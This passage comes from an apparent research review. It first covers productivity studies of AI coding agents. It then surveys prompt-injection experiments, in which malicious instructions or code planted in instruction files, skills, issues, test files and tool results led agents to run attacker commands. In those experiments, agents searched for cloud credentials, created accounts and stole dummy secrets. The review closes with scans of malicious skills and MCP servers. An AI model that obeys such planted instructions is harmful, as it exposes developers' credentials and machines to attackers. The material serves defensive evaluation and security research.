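*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines what happens after developers submit their code. It uses records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The records cover code, task lists, calendars and AI use, and come from Jellyfish, a company that sells analytics on engineering teams.

Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at a firm after it adopts a tool with the change over the same period at firms that adopted later or not at all. This comparison measures the tool's effect only if the firms would have changed in similar ways without it. They argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay adoption at some firms more than others, for reasons largely unrelated to how fast those firms are growing.

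After firms adopted agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and opened 23% more pull requests. The corresponding increases for earlier tools, which mostly suggested code, were 12%, 9% and 5%, and only the 9% increase in commits was statistically significant. These estimates average over everyone at a firm, including people who never used the new tool, which may explain why they are lower than those from studies of individual adopters.

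Chen and Stratton measured output by counting the issues that teams resolved, which happens once the work is in live use, and epics, which are whole projects or features. Agents had small positive effects on both, but neither was statistically significant. The estimates rule out a rise in output of more than 12% of the starting level, but are compatible with no gain or with a gain of 8%, which many firms would value. Counting issues would understate growth if the issues had become larger, so the researchers used machine learning to predict how long each one would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change.

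Review delayed the extra code. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of submissions needed revision. Slower review can cancel a gain in output. Suppose a hypothetical team submits 100 pull requests a month and its reviewers can handle 110. Agents raise submissions by 23%, to 123, but only 110 get through, so output rises by 10%. If each review also takes 10% longer, the reviewers can handle only 100, so output returns to its original level and the backlog grows.

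According to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team any more. She said the bottlenecks had become verification, code review and security.

A team with overloaded reviewers gains little from agents that write code faster, so restricting those agents for security would not slow it down much. The team also relies on review to catch insecure code, so a large increase in submissions puts pressure on one of its safeguards.

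### From written code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traced the gain through more stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It distinguished between autocomplete, interactive agents that work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents that take a task and return a pull request.

The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier. Comparing adopters with other developers in the same year would have been less reliable, because many of those others may have used AI without leaving a public trace. The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, each relative to the developer's own earlier activity.

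| Weekly activity | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

With interactive agents, developers changed more than eight times as many lines as before but published only 20% more releases (packaged versions of a program for other people to use). For a developer who adopts all three kinds of tool, the combined effect is about 180% more commits and 30% more releases.

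Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor A while human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

G = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output in the next stage, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. When σ is below 1, more code is of limited use without more people to check and combine it. The autocomplete results fit best with θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, which gives ρ = −3.

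Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. With these values, the formula predicts 1.55 times as many files, close to the observed 1.51. Feeding each result into the next stage gives 1.09 times as many releases, compared with an observed 1.10. Even if the number of lines were infinite, the formula would give only about 1.09 times as many releases. In this model, autocomplete already provided nearly all the benefit that typing code faster could bring, so further gains have to come from help with the later stages.

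Agents also help with some of the work that follows writing code. Interactive agents raised files, commits and pull requests by much more than the model predicts from their effect on lines of code alone. Autonomous agents did the same for pull requests, which they prepare themselves. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as tools take over more of the later work. The model's exact figures deserve less weight than the overall pattern, because it has only two adjustable values, which are assumed to be the same at every stage, and it doesn't account for developers moving their effort to where it is scarce.

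The percentages are averages of each developer's own percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% increase. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. Full-time professionals are probably more like the most active quarter.

Developers may also adopt a tool just as they begin a burst of work. To test how much this could affect the results, the researchers applied their method to two products without AI. A GitHub Pro subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, which packages software to run in isolation, was followed by a lasting 23% rise. Even if the Docker rise came entirely from developers being busier, a bias of that size would explain only part of the 109% rise for interactive agents.

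The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months has so far not grown. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data don't show which explanation is right.

### What autonomy adds

All these studies mainly concern the productivity gain from using AI coding assistants. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reported that a University of Chicago study found a 39% increase in merged pull requests at companies that made Cursor's agent their default. That figure also mainly concerns the gain from use, since developers at those companies may still have been approving the agent's commands.

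The closest published measure of the gain from autonomy comes from Anthropic. In August 2026 it reported that customers on its team and enterprise plans who use auto mode, Claude Code's automated review, "ship about 25% more PRs". Anthropic did not say whom it compared these users with, over what period, or whether it adjusted for differences between the groups.

Without that information, the figure doesn't show that auto mode caused the increase. For example, a company might have ten enthusiastic developers who each merge ten pull requests a week and ten others who each merge eight. If only the enthusiasts switch to auto mode, auto mode users will merge 25% more than their colleagues even if nobody's output changes. Developers may also choose auto mode for tasks that suit it, such as many small, similar fixes, and those tasks produce more pull requests in any mode.

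The 25% would instead understate the gain over sessions with permission prompts if Anthropic's comparison group included many sessions in bypass mode, which also skips those prompts.

Even if the 25% increase in pull requests is accurate, it saves less time per task than the 0.25 hours assumed in the earlier worked example. A developer who completes 200 tasks in 160 hours a month spends 48 minutes on each. Completing 25% more in the same hours reduces that to about 38 minutes, so t, the time saved per task, is 0.16 hours. At $80 an hour, the monthly value of not supervising the agent drops from $4,000 to $2,560. It drops further if the additional pull requests then wait for review.

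Demirer and colleagues provide the best estimate with a published method. In their data, autonomous agents added 34% to a developer's earlier number of commits and 72% to pull requests. Among the most active quarter of developers, the agents added only 7% to commits. These figures count everything the agent produced as a gain, including code that the developer would otherwise have written. The pull request figure also includes pull requests that were opened but never merged.

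The comparison also does not separate supervised from unsupervised work. The researchers count Claude Code on a developer's own computer as interactive even if the developer has turned off every prompt. The agents they count as autonomous, Copilot's cloud agent and the remote version of Codex, run on other machines. This classification limits what the estimate can show about permission prompts. But because the autonomous agents ran elsewhere, developers got whatever output they added without giving an unsupervised program access to the files and keys on their laptops.

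*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that autonomous agents brought meaningful gains in speed only to projects that were new to AI tools. Code complexity and the number of warnings rose whether or not a project had used AI tools before. For a team that already uses an AI editor, adopting agents might therefore add maintenance work without increasing output much.

The gain probably also depends on the length of the task. Permission prompts hardly slow down a five-minute fix that the developer is watching, but one unanswered prompt can stop a long job. The robotics company Nuro, one of Anthropic's customers, runs research agents overnight and reviews their pull requests in the morning, which would be impossible if someone had to approve each command. In Murphy-Hill and colleagues' survey, a senior engineer described letting the agent work for 10 to 15 minutes at a time while reviewing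 other people's code or sitting in meetings. An average such as 25% combines tasks where autonomy saves no time with tasks that nobody would attempt without it.

A developer who answers 60 prompts a day and spends ten seconds on each uses ten minutes. If the agent also waits five minutes at each of 12 prompts because the developer is busy elsewhere, the work finishes an hour later. Only the ten minutes and the time lost to interruptions belong in t, since the developer was doing other things during that hour. The delay matters when someone is waiting for the result, and the developer can often avoid it by running long jobs without prompts on a separate machine and keeping prompts for work on the laptop.

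None of these studies randomly assigned permission prompts, automated review or a sandbox to developers and compared their output, so it remains unknown how much each restriction slows them down. A team could test this by randomly choosing which of its tasks get prompts. METR's experience suggests that developers would have to include the tasks they least want to supervise, because autonomy is likely to save the most time on those.

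## Experiments with malicious instructions in material the assistant reads

The worked example used a 60% chance that an agent obeys a malicious instruction, or 5% with a better model. Researchers estimate this probability, s in the formula, by attacking agents, and their results range from 0% to 96%. Much of that spread comes from differences in where the instruction sits, what the developer asked for and what the researchers count as a success.

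### How a test works

Researchers put a malicious instruction in something the agent will read, such as an instruction file or a web page. They give the agent an ordinary coding task, let it work on an isolated machine and record what it does. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent takes the harmful action. If an agent runs the planted command in 30 of 50 attempts, the rate is 60%.

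*CodeIPI*, a test from the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows the usual precautions. The agent works in a container with planted dummy secrets and no outside connection. Of the 45 cases, 35 contain an injection and 10 are harmless. The harmless cases are there to catch an agent that refuses every task, which would be useless despite having an attack success rate of zero.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Some require a dummy secret to reach a server they control. Others count any run in which the agent executes the planted command, or even says that it will. A run in which the agent says it will execute the command but fails to do so therefore counts as a success only under the loosest definition.

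### AIShellJack

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes AIShellJack, the earliest large test of this kind on coding tools, which was run on Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Its 314 attack cases are based on a public library of commands that security teams use to test their defenses. The cases cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do once they reach a computer.

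For each case, the researchers added a malicious instruction to an instruction file, loaded the file into one of five real projects and asked the assistant to tidy up the code according to the file. The projects were written in TypeScript, Python, C++ and JavaScript and had between 1,400 and 10,000 lines. Both products ran commands without asking for approval. The researchers used software to compare the commands the assistant ran with the one the attacker wanted. Two researchers then checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. They found that the software had identified successful attacks with 99.1% accuracy, and that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the intended action in full.

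When Cursor chose the model automatically, between 66.9% and 84.1% of attacks succeeded, depending on the project. The researchers then compared tools and models on the TypeScript project.

| Tool | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
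| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

In Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more vulnerable than the other named model, but in Copilot it was less vulnerable. The software around a model therefore affects the result considerably, and a rate measured in one product may not hold in another. When Copilot with Gemini failed to carry out an attack, the usual reason was that it ran only the commands the real task needed, which happened in 44.9% of cases. The researchers did not record the assistants' reasoning, so it is unclear whether Copilot recognized the attacks or overlooked them.

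The harm also varied by type. These figures cover Cursor's automatic setting across all five projects.

| What the attack was meant to do | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Explore the machine and its files | 280 | 91.1% |
| Disrupt services or destroy data | 100 | 83.0% |
| Gain higher permissions | 190 | 71.5% |
| Find passwords and keys | 195 | 68.2% |
| Keep access for later | 185 | 62.7% |
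| Send data out | 45 | 55.6% |

The top row includes some commands that do little damage by themselves, such as listing a computer's settings. In more serious cases, assistants searched for stored cloud credentials, created user accounts and changed the files that control who may log in. Assistants also adapted their approach. One looking for cloud credentials first searched the whole disk, then only the folders where users keep their files.

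In a smaller experiment with 20 attacks, the developer's request had little effect on how many succeeded. Between 15 and 19 did, whether or not the request mentioned the instruction file, and even when it concerned a different task. The wording of the malicious text had a much larger effect, with successes ranging from 0 to 19. A low success rate in any test may therefore mean only that the researchers chose weak wording.

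Liu and colleagues ran each case once per setup. Gore (2026) observed in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* that randomness in a model's output makes security test results inconsistent, so a single run is weak evidence about any one attack. The overall rates are steadier because they combine hundreds of attacks, but they come from tests of 2025 products and models that their makers have since replaced.

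### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In July 2026 Trajectory Labs tested much newer products in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. The evaluation used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times, making 720 attempts per model. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked sensitive data, financial fraud or stolen login details.

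| Product and model | Mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode (automated review) | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review (automated review) | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access (bypass mode) | 19.03% |

If the 0.09% covers the same three Claude models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing left to block, so the test can't show how much protection it adds. For Codex, where more attacks got past the model, automated review was associated with about two thirds fewer successful attacks.

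When none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n, by a common statistical rule of thumb. With no successes in 720 attempts, that limit is about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent attacks, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

Trajectory Labs had optimized those attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested. This might have put the newer Claude models at a disadvantage, since related models may share weaknesses, or helped them, if Anthropic had already fixed the weaknesses it knew of in Opus 4.7. Nobody had tuned the attacks to the models under test, though a determined attacker could do so.

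The comparison between companies has other limits. Anthropic, which published the results, makes one of the two products. Both products used a browser tool built by Trajectory Labs that lacked the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results were published.

### Why the two studies do not show a trend

Attack success was as high as 84% in the earlier study and almost zero in the one a year later. Newer models are probably harder to hijack, but we can't tell by how much from these two studies, because they differ in nearly everything else.

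| | AIShellJack | Trajectory Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Cursor and GitHub Copilot, 2025 | Claude Code and Codex, July 2026 |
| Where the instruction was | An instruction file in the project | Results returned by tools, including a browser |
| Attacks | 314 commands, mostly presented in the same way | 72 scenarios optimized against Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Runs of each attack | One per setup | Ten per model and mode |

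Where a malicious instruction appears may matter most. Developers add instruction files for the assistant to follow, whereas it should not take orders from a web page. A model can learn to ignore commands on web pages and still obey a malicious line in an instruction file, because following instruction files is usually correct.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that a model that resisted all 140 handwritten attacks in a browser could still fail when the attack came in a skill file. Malicious skills succeeded in 33.3% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8% on GPT-5.4. These rates pool a few of the 54 attack methods the researchers wrote, so they don't describe a typical malicious skill. They do show that a model's resistance to attacks in a browser does not carry over to coding.

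### Skills, issues and repository files

Several other 2026 studies used material that coding agents handle every day. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, hid commands in 2,826 skill files, using the same public library as AIShellJack, and collected 5,629 usable runs. *PhantomSkill* (2026) compared malicious instructions in a skill with harmful code inside it. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, planted harmful code in 20 real repositories.

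Vaughan (2026) summarizes IssueTrojanBench, a benchmark in which Singh, Yang and Chen put the malicious request in an issue that the agent has to resolve. In a separate summary, Vaughan (2026) describes ClawTrojan, by Tan and colleagues. Its attacks unfold over several steps through files in the agent's workspace, and no single step looks malicious.

| Test | Where the harm was | Agent or model | Attack success rate |
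|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Instruction in a skill | Gemini CLI | 95.5–96.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Instruction in a skill | Qwen Code | 71.6–74.0% |
| *PhantomSkill* | Plain instruction in a skill | Recent coding agents | No successes |
| *PhantomSkill* | Code in a skill | Recent coding agents | 58.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Code in a repository | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 8.6–45.5%, depending on the task |
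| IssueTrojanBench | Issue | Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop | 66.5% |
| ClawTrojan | Workspace files, over several steps | GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0–95.5% |

Two of these tests put malicious instructions in skill files, and one found no successes while the other found a 96% success rate. They used different agents and wording, and AIShellJack had already shown how much wording affects the results. Yang and colleagues also made success easier to achieve by telling the agent to look through the available skills and carry out the necessary steps, and by counting a stated intention to run the command as a success. Their figures are best read as a measure of how often an agent accepts a malicious skill when its task involves looking in the skills folder.

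The failed attacks in that study are not very reassuring either, because the agents explicitly recognized a danger in only 1.99% of all runs. More often, an attack failed because the agent overlooked the command or mentioned it without committing to run it. The result for Qwen Code is less certain than its narrow range suggests, because the three AI models that judged the transcripts agreed with one another no more often than they would by chance. After automatic corrections, however, the final labels agreed well with a human check.

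Harmful code poses a different problem from harmful instructions. An agent may be very good at ignoring orders from strangers and still run a stranger's code, because the developer asked it to run the tests and the code is in the tests. In the main experiment by Zhu and colleagues, which comprised 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4, the success rate depended heavily on the request:

- running the tests: 45.5%;
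- installing and building the project: 24.9%;
- adding a feature: 14.8%;
- fixing a bug: 8.6%.

These figures count only completed thefts, in which a dummy secret reached the researchers' server. A developer who ran the same tests by hand would also have run the harmful code. An agent can read the files first and warn the developer, but agents seldom did so when the task was to run tests. In one comparison, they gave a warning in 30.9% of installation runs but only 8.2% of test runs, although they had opened the planted file in most runs of both kinds. They seemed to treat test files as something to run rather than inspect, unlike installation files.

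The researchers also gave Codex security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code. The agent then gave more warnings, but the number of successful attacks did not clearly fall, often because the warning came after the code had run. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant of the agents tested, though it too was most vulnerable when running tests.

A low rate can also mean that the agent did less work. In one repository, the agent responded to a detailed request by making 52 tool calls and running six test commands, one of which set off the attack. When given a terse request for the same change, it made 37 tool calls and ran two test commands, and it avoided the attack only because it checked its work less thoroughly and never ran the harmful test.

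The developer's choice of task mattered here but not in AIShellJack, probably because an agent reads an instruction file whatever the task, while code in a test file does nothing until somebody runs it. A developer can therefore reduce the risk from malicious test files by having an agent edit an unfamiliar project on the laptop and run its tests elsewhere. Changing the task gives little protection against a malicious instruction file.

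IssueTrojanBench, published in the same month as the Trajectory Labs evaluation, also tested Claude Code and Codex, but 66.5% of its malicious issues got past every safeguard. An agent has more reason to obey an issue than a web page, since the developer has asked it to do what the issue describes. One type of attack presents a disguised package as a project dependency for the agent to install. According to Vaughan, whatever protection the agents had came mostly from the model's refusals rather than the software around it.

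ClawTrojan's high rates apply to models without added defenses. The same models had rates near zero on standard tests that deliver an attack in a single turn. An agent that keeps notes and files between tasks can therefore pass a common security test and still be easy to attack over several days of work.

In the earlier worked example, the expected monthly loss is $10,000 multiplied by s, so it depends heavily on which test supplies s. If s is 0.1%, the loss is $10. If s is 45.5%, the rate for Codex when running tests, the loss is $4,550, more than the $4,000 of time saved. A developer should therefore use a value of s measured on the kind of material the agent will read, and a value of p for the same kind of material.

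### What a low rate means when attackers try again

Measuring progress requires running the same attacks on successive models. The security company Gray Swan does this with a benchmark that covers coding, other tool use and controlling a computer through its screen. The benchmark draws about 1,800 attacks from public competitions and estimates how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once in 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

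The results below come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the model's safety tests. The Claude models had no safeguards specific to prompt injection.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

For coding alone, Fable 5.1's rate after 15 attempts was 0.3%. In roughly half of the coding runs, a separate safeguard against cyberattacks had passed the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the figure describes the combined system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a rate of 8.5% after 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' figures are not strictly comparable, because the companies used slightly different sets of attacks and different safeguards,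 but within each company the newer model did much better.

If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^k

For Claude Opus 5, q is 0.004, so the formula predicts a success rate of 1 − 0.996^15, or 5.8%, within 15 attempts. Gray Swan measured 4.8%. The formula overestimates slightly because attempts in the same scenario are not independent, since attacks may succeed repeatedly in some scenarios and never in others.

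An attack on a popular project can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to succeed against any one developer. Suppose an attacker places the same malicious instructions where 1,000 agents will read them, and each agent has a 0.1% chance of obeying. The attacker can expect one victim on average, and has a 63% chance of getting at least one if the agents respond independently. If the agents all use the same model, their responses will tend to be alike, which makes both no victims and many victims more likely.

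The formula also assumes that q stays the same, whereas real attackers learn from failure. A review of 78 studies by Maloyan and Namiot, summarized in *42 Ways to Hack Your Coding Agent* (Vaughan, 2026), found that attacks adapted to a defense got past leading defenses 78% to 93% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges a similar effect in Gray Swan's benchmark. Models that took part in the competitions usually score worse on it because people had tailored attacks to them, so Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the published rates therefore describe models that nobody had yet attacked individually.

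### Whether better models can solve the problem

The system cards are the best evidence that training can make prompt injection rare. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker, rewarding resistance to malicious instructions while preserving the ability to finish legitimate tasks. In its internal tests of injections in outside content, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%, which reduced the failure rate to about one eighteenth of its earlier level. On this view, a model that can work out from context whose wishes to follow doesn't need a physical barrier between instructions and data.

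Liu and colleagues take the opposite view in their 2026 article on coding assistants. They call the root cause "architectural, not behavioral", because the model receives instructions and data in one stream. Training can make the model less likely to confuse the two, but very good average results against known attacks don't guarantee that it will resist a new one. Jha and colleagues likewise found that most proposed defenses rely on a model's judgment, and they call for limits on an agent's authority that can be enforced whatever the model decides.

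A working attack from the AI Now Institute, a research organization, supports this argument. According to the institute's *Exploit Brief*, the attack can make Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in auto-review run an attacker's code while they check someone else's software for security flaws. The vulnerable models include Claude Sonnet 5, which had no failures in auto mode in the Trajectory Labs evaluation. One working attack doesn't establish how often such attacks succeed, but it does show that having no failures in that evaluation doesn't make the model immune.

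Those who rely on better models can reply that developers accept imperfect protection everywhere else, and that a small enough s makes the expected loss small. They can also add layers of defense. Anthropic scans incoming material for injections and separately reviews the agent's outgoing actions, so an attack has to get past both. This helps most if the two layers fail on different attacks, but Vyskočil and colleagues warn that one attacker might trick both.

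The structural view also has a difficulty, because software work depends on legitimate instructions in outside text. Some part of the system must still decide which instructions to follow, and at present that is usually the model. It is therefore easier to build a hard limit on what the agent can access than on which instructions it follows.

Advocates of model-based defenses have stronger evidence on how quickly attack success rates are falling, but advocates of structural defenses have the better argument about what those rates can guarantee. A fairer test of how quickly the rates are falling would let outside attackers tune skills, issues and repository files against a current model over many attempts. Even completely separating instructions from data would not stop the attacks that Zhu and colleagues tested, because in those attacks the agent follows the developer's own instruction to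 run the tests, and the code it runs causes the harm.

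## Scans of packages, skills and plugins

The chance that an agent comes across a malicious instruction, p in the worked example, depends on what strangers have put in the package registries, skill marketplaces and MCP server directories it uses. Published figures for the share of skills with something wrong range from about 0.1% to almost half, mainly because researchers count different things.

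### What Snyk counted

The security company Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills in early February. They came from ClawHub, a marketplace that mainly serves the personal agent OpenClaw, and from the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, a more general directory. Snyk's scanner combined fixed rules with language models and found at least one critical problem in 534 skills, or 13.4%. Three kinds of finding count as critical:

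- prompt injection, meaning hidden or deceptive instructions outside the skill's stated purpose;
- malicious code, such as a backdoor or data theft in the skill's scripts;
- a suspicious download, such as software from an unknown website or a password-protected archive.

A critical finding does not prove that a skill is malicious. The most common kind on ClawHub was the suspicious download, found in 10.9% of skills, and the unknown website involved may host malware or a hobbyist's harmless tool. Snyk's researchers checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious, or 1.9% of all the skills they scanned. The 1,467 "malicious payloads" in Snyk's headline are all the skills with a problem of any severity, including careless handling of passwords.

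Snyk sells security tools and promoted several of them in the same post. It reports that its critical detectors raised no false alarms on the 100 popular skills and caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious ones. Neither test was demanding, because Snyk had tuned the detectors to avoid false alarms on widely used skills, and the scanner had already flagged the confirmed malicious ones. The catch rate therefore leaves out any malicious skills that the scanner missed.

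*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, the company's fuller report by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, counts 34 ClawHub skills with exposed passwords or keys, fewer than 1%, whereas the post said 10.9%. The post's figure matches the rate for suspicious downloads, so it may be a copying error.

### Skills that misbehaved when run

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate real attacks from code that only looked risky by running the skills. They collected 98,380 skills from two other directories in January 2026 and used pattern matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious ones. They ran each of these in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network connections and file changes. Two researchers then independently examined the 762 skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157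 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection.

The true number could be higher. The researchers reviewed a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks the tests had missed. If that rate holds for all unconfirmed candidates, the collection contained about 80 more malicious skills. Another 93.2% of the reviewed candidates contained triggers that had not fired within the 60-second limit. These triggers are not necessarily harmful, but a one-minute test cannot rule out harm.

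The number could also be lower. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) rechecked the 157 skills for evidence of intent to harm users and confirmed only 95. The rest were harmless, risky but legitimate, or impossible to classify. Liu, Chen and colleagues had reported all 157 to the directories and took their removal as confirmation, but an operator might remove a reported skill simply to be safe.

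In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read every file in 6,309 skills from two marketplaces in July and August. The model classified 5.4% of the skills as malicious or suspicious. Roughly a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were published openly as hacking tools, which security testers use legitimately.

| Scan | Skills | What the researchers counted | Share |
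|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 3,984 | At least one critical finding | 13.4% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Malicious after a check by hand | 1.9% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | Judged malicious or suspicious by a model | 5.4% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Matched a suspicious pattern | 4.4% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious after a run and a check by hand | 0.16% |
| Yang, Ying and colleagues | The same 98,380 | Still malicious after a second check | 0.10% |

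Human review greatly reduced the number of malicious skills found by both the Snyk scan and the one by Liu, Chen and colleagues. The two scans still differ about twelvefold on confirmed cases. Part of the difference may be real, because they covered different marketplaces and attackers were uploading skills to ClawHub in bulk when Snyk ran its scan.

### When scanners disagree

ClawHub runs several scanners on each skill. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them on 67,453 skills. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had a warning from just one scanner. The scanners look for different things. VirusTotal checks bundled files with about 70 antivirus engines, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses what a skill's instructions would let an agent do. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawHub's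 automated review judged malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. The researchers, who work for NVIDIA and the foundation behind OpenClaw, conclude that a marketplace needs several layers of checks. The comparison can't show which scanner is right, because the automated review takes the scanners' results into account.

Many scanner warnings about skills look harmless in the context of the surrounding project. A skill that reads cloud credentials looks alarming in isolation but ordinary in a project for managing cloud servers. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged, using a language model to compare each skill with the rest of its repository. Only 15 of the flagged cases (0.52%) remained suspicious. The sample left out ClawHub, where skills come without a repository to compare. An attacker could also make a malicious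 skill look ordinary by building a convincing project around it.

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. If π is the share of skills that are malicious, m the scanner's miss rate and f the share of harmless skills that it flags, the chance that a flagged skill is malicious is

P(malicious | flagged) = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

Yang, Ying and colleagues tested six detectors on skills with known labels. The best of those that marketplaces use, Cisco's skill-scanner, missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills, of which 160 (0.16%) are malicious. The scanner would catch 152 of these but also flag about 17,800 harmless skills, so fewer than 1% of flagged skills would be malicious. A clean result would be more informative, because only about 1 in 10,000 of the skills that passed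 would be malicious, compared with 1 in 625 before the scan.

These error rates come partly from attacks that researchers wrote for testing, so they may not hold for real attacks. SkillSpector advises against installing 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub. Following that advice rules out nearly half the marketplace, but developers who get used to ignoring it will also ignore valid warnings.

### Harmless skills with a lot of access

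A skill can add risk without being malicious. Pandey and colleagues found signs that half of the skills could run shell commands and that 13% could reach credentials. About one in ten combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and an outside connection, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta. Four in five of the skills with the two highest exposure ratings showed no sign of malicious intent.

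A skill has only the rights that the agent already had, but it gives the agent new reasons to use them. A skill that summarizes web pages brings strangers' text into every session that uses it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetch such outside content, as do 9 of the 100 popular skills on skills.sh. A scan for malicious skills would rightly pass most of these, but they add places from which an injection can arrive.

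### MCP servers and instruction files

Scans of MCP servers mostly look for security flaws that an outsider could exploit rather than for servers built to attack their users. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) located 640 working servers on the public internet in July 2026, tested 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, including ways to read databases and private files. Of the tested servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard way of controlling who may connect. These servers were not necessarily all insecure, since some may have used another method or offered only public data.

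The servers also came and went quickly. Of 464 running at one check, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. A developer's agent may therefore lose a server it depends on, and a scan of such a server soon goes out of date.

Padilla's test did not cover servers that developers install on their own computers. These aren't reachable from the internet, but they run with the developer's access rights, so a flaw in one can expose the whole machine. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 119 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, and confirmed that 24 concerned MCP. Most were of critical or high severity, and they affected servers, the programs that connect to them and the toolkits for building both. The catalogue contains only flaws that somebody found and reported, so the count doesn't show what share of servers is unsafe.

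A server can also change after a developer has approved it. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of an MCP registry, compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that the registry keeps no versions of the servers' tool descriptions. A developer who checked a server's descriptions last month therefore can't use the registry to see whether they have changed.

Shared instruction files are harder to survey because many reach the developer inside a repository, without passing through a marketplace that could scan them. The skill scans give some idea of where to look. In the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious, 84.2% of the security problems were in the written instructions and only 8.5% in the scripts. A tool that inspects only code would miss most of these problems, and an instruction file may contain no code. But the share of malicious skills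 is a poor guide to the share of malicious instruction files, since different people publish the two for different reasons.

### Packages that do not exist

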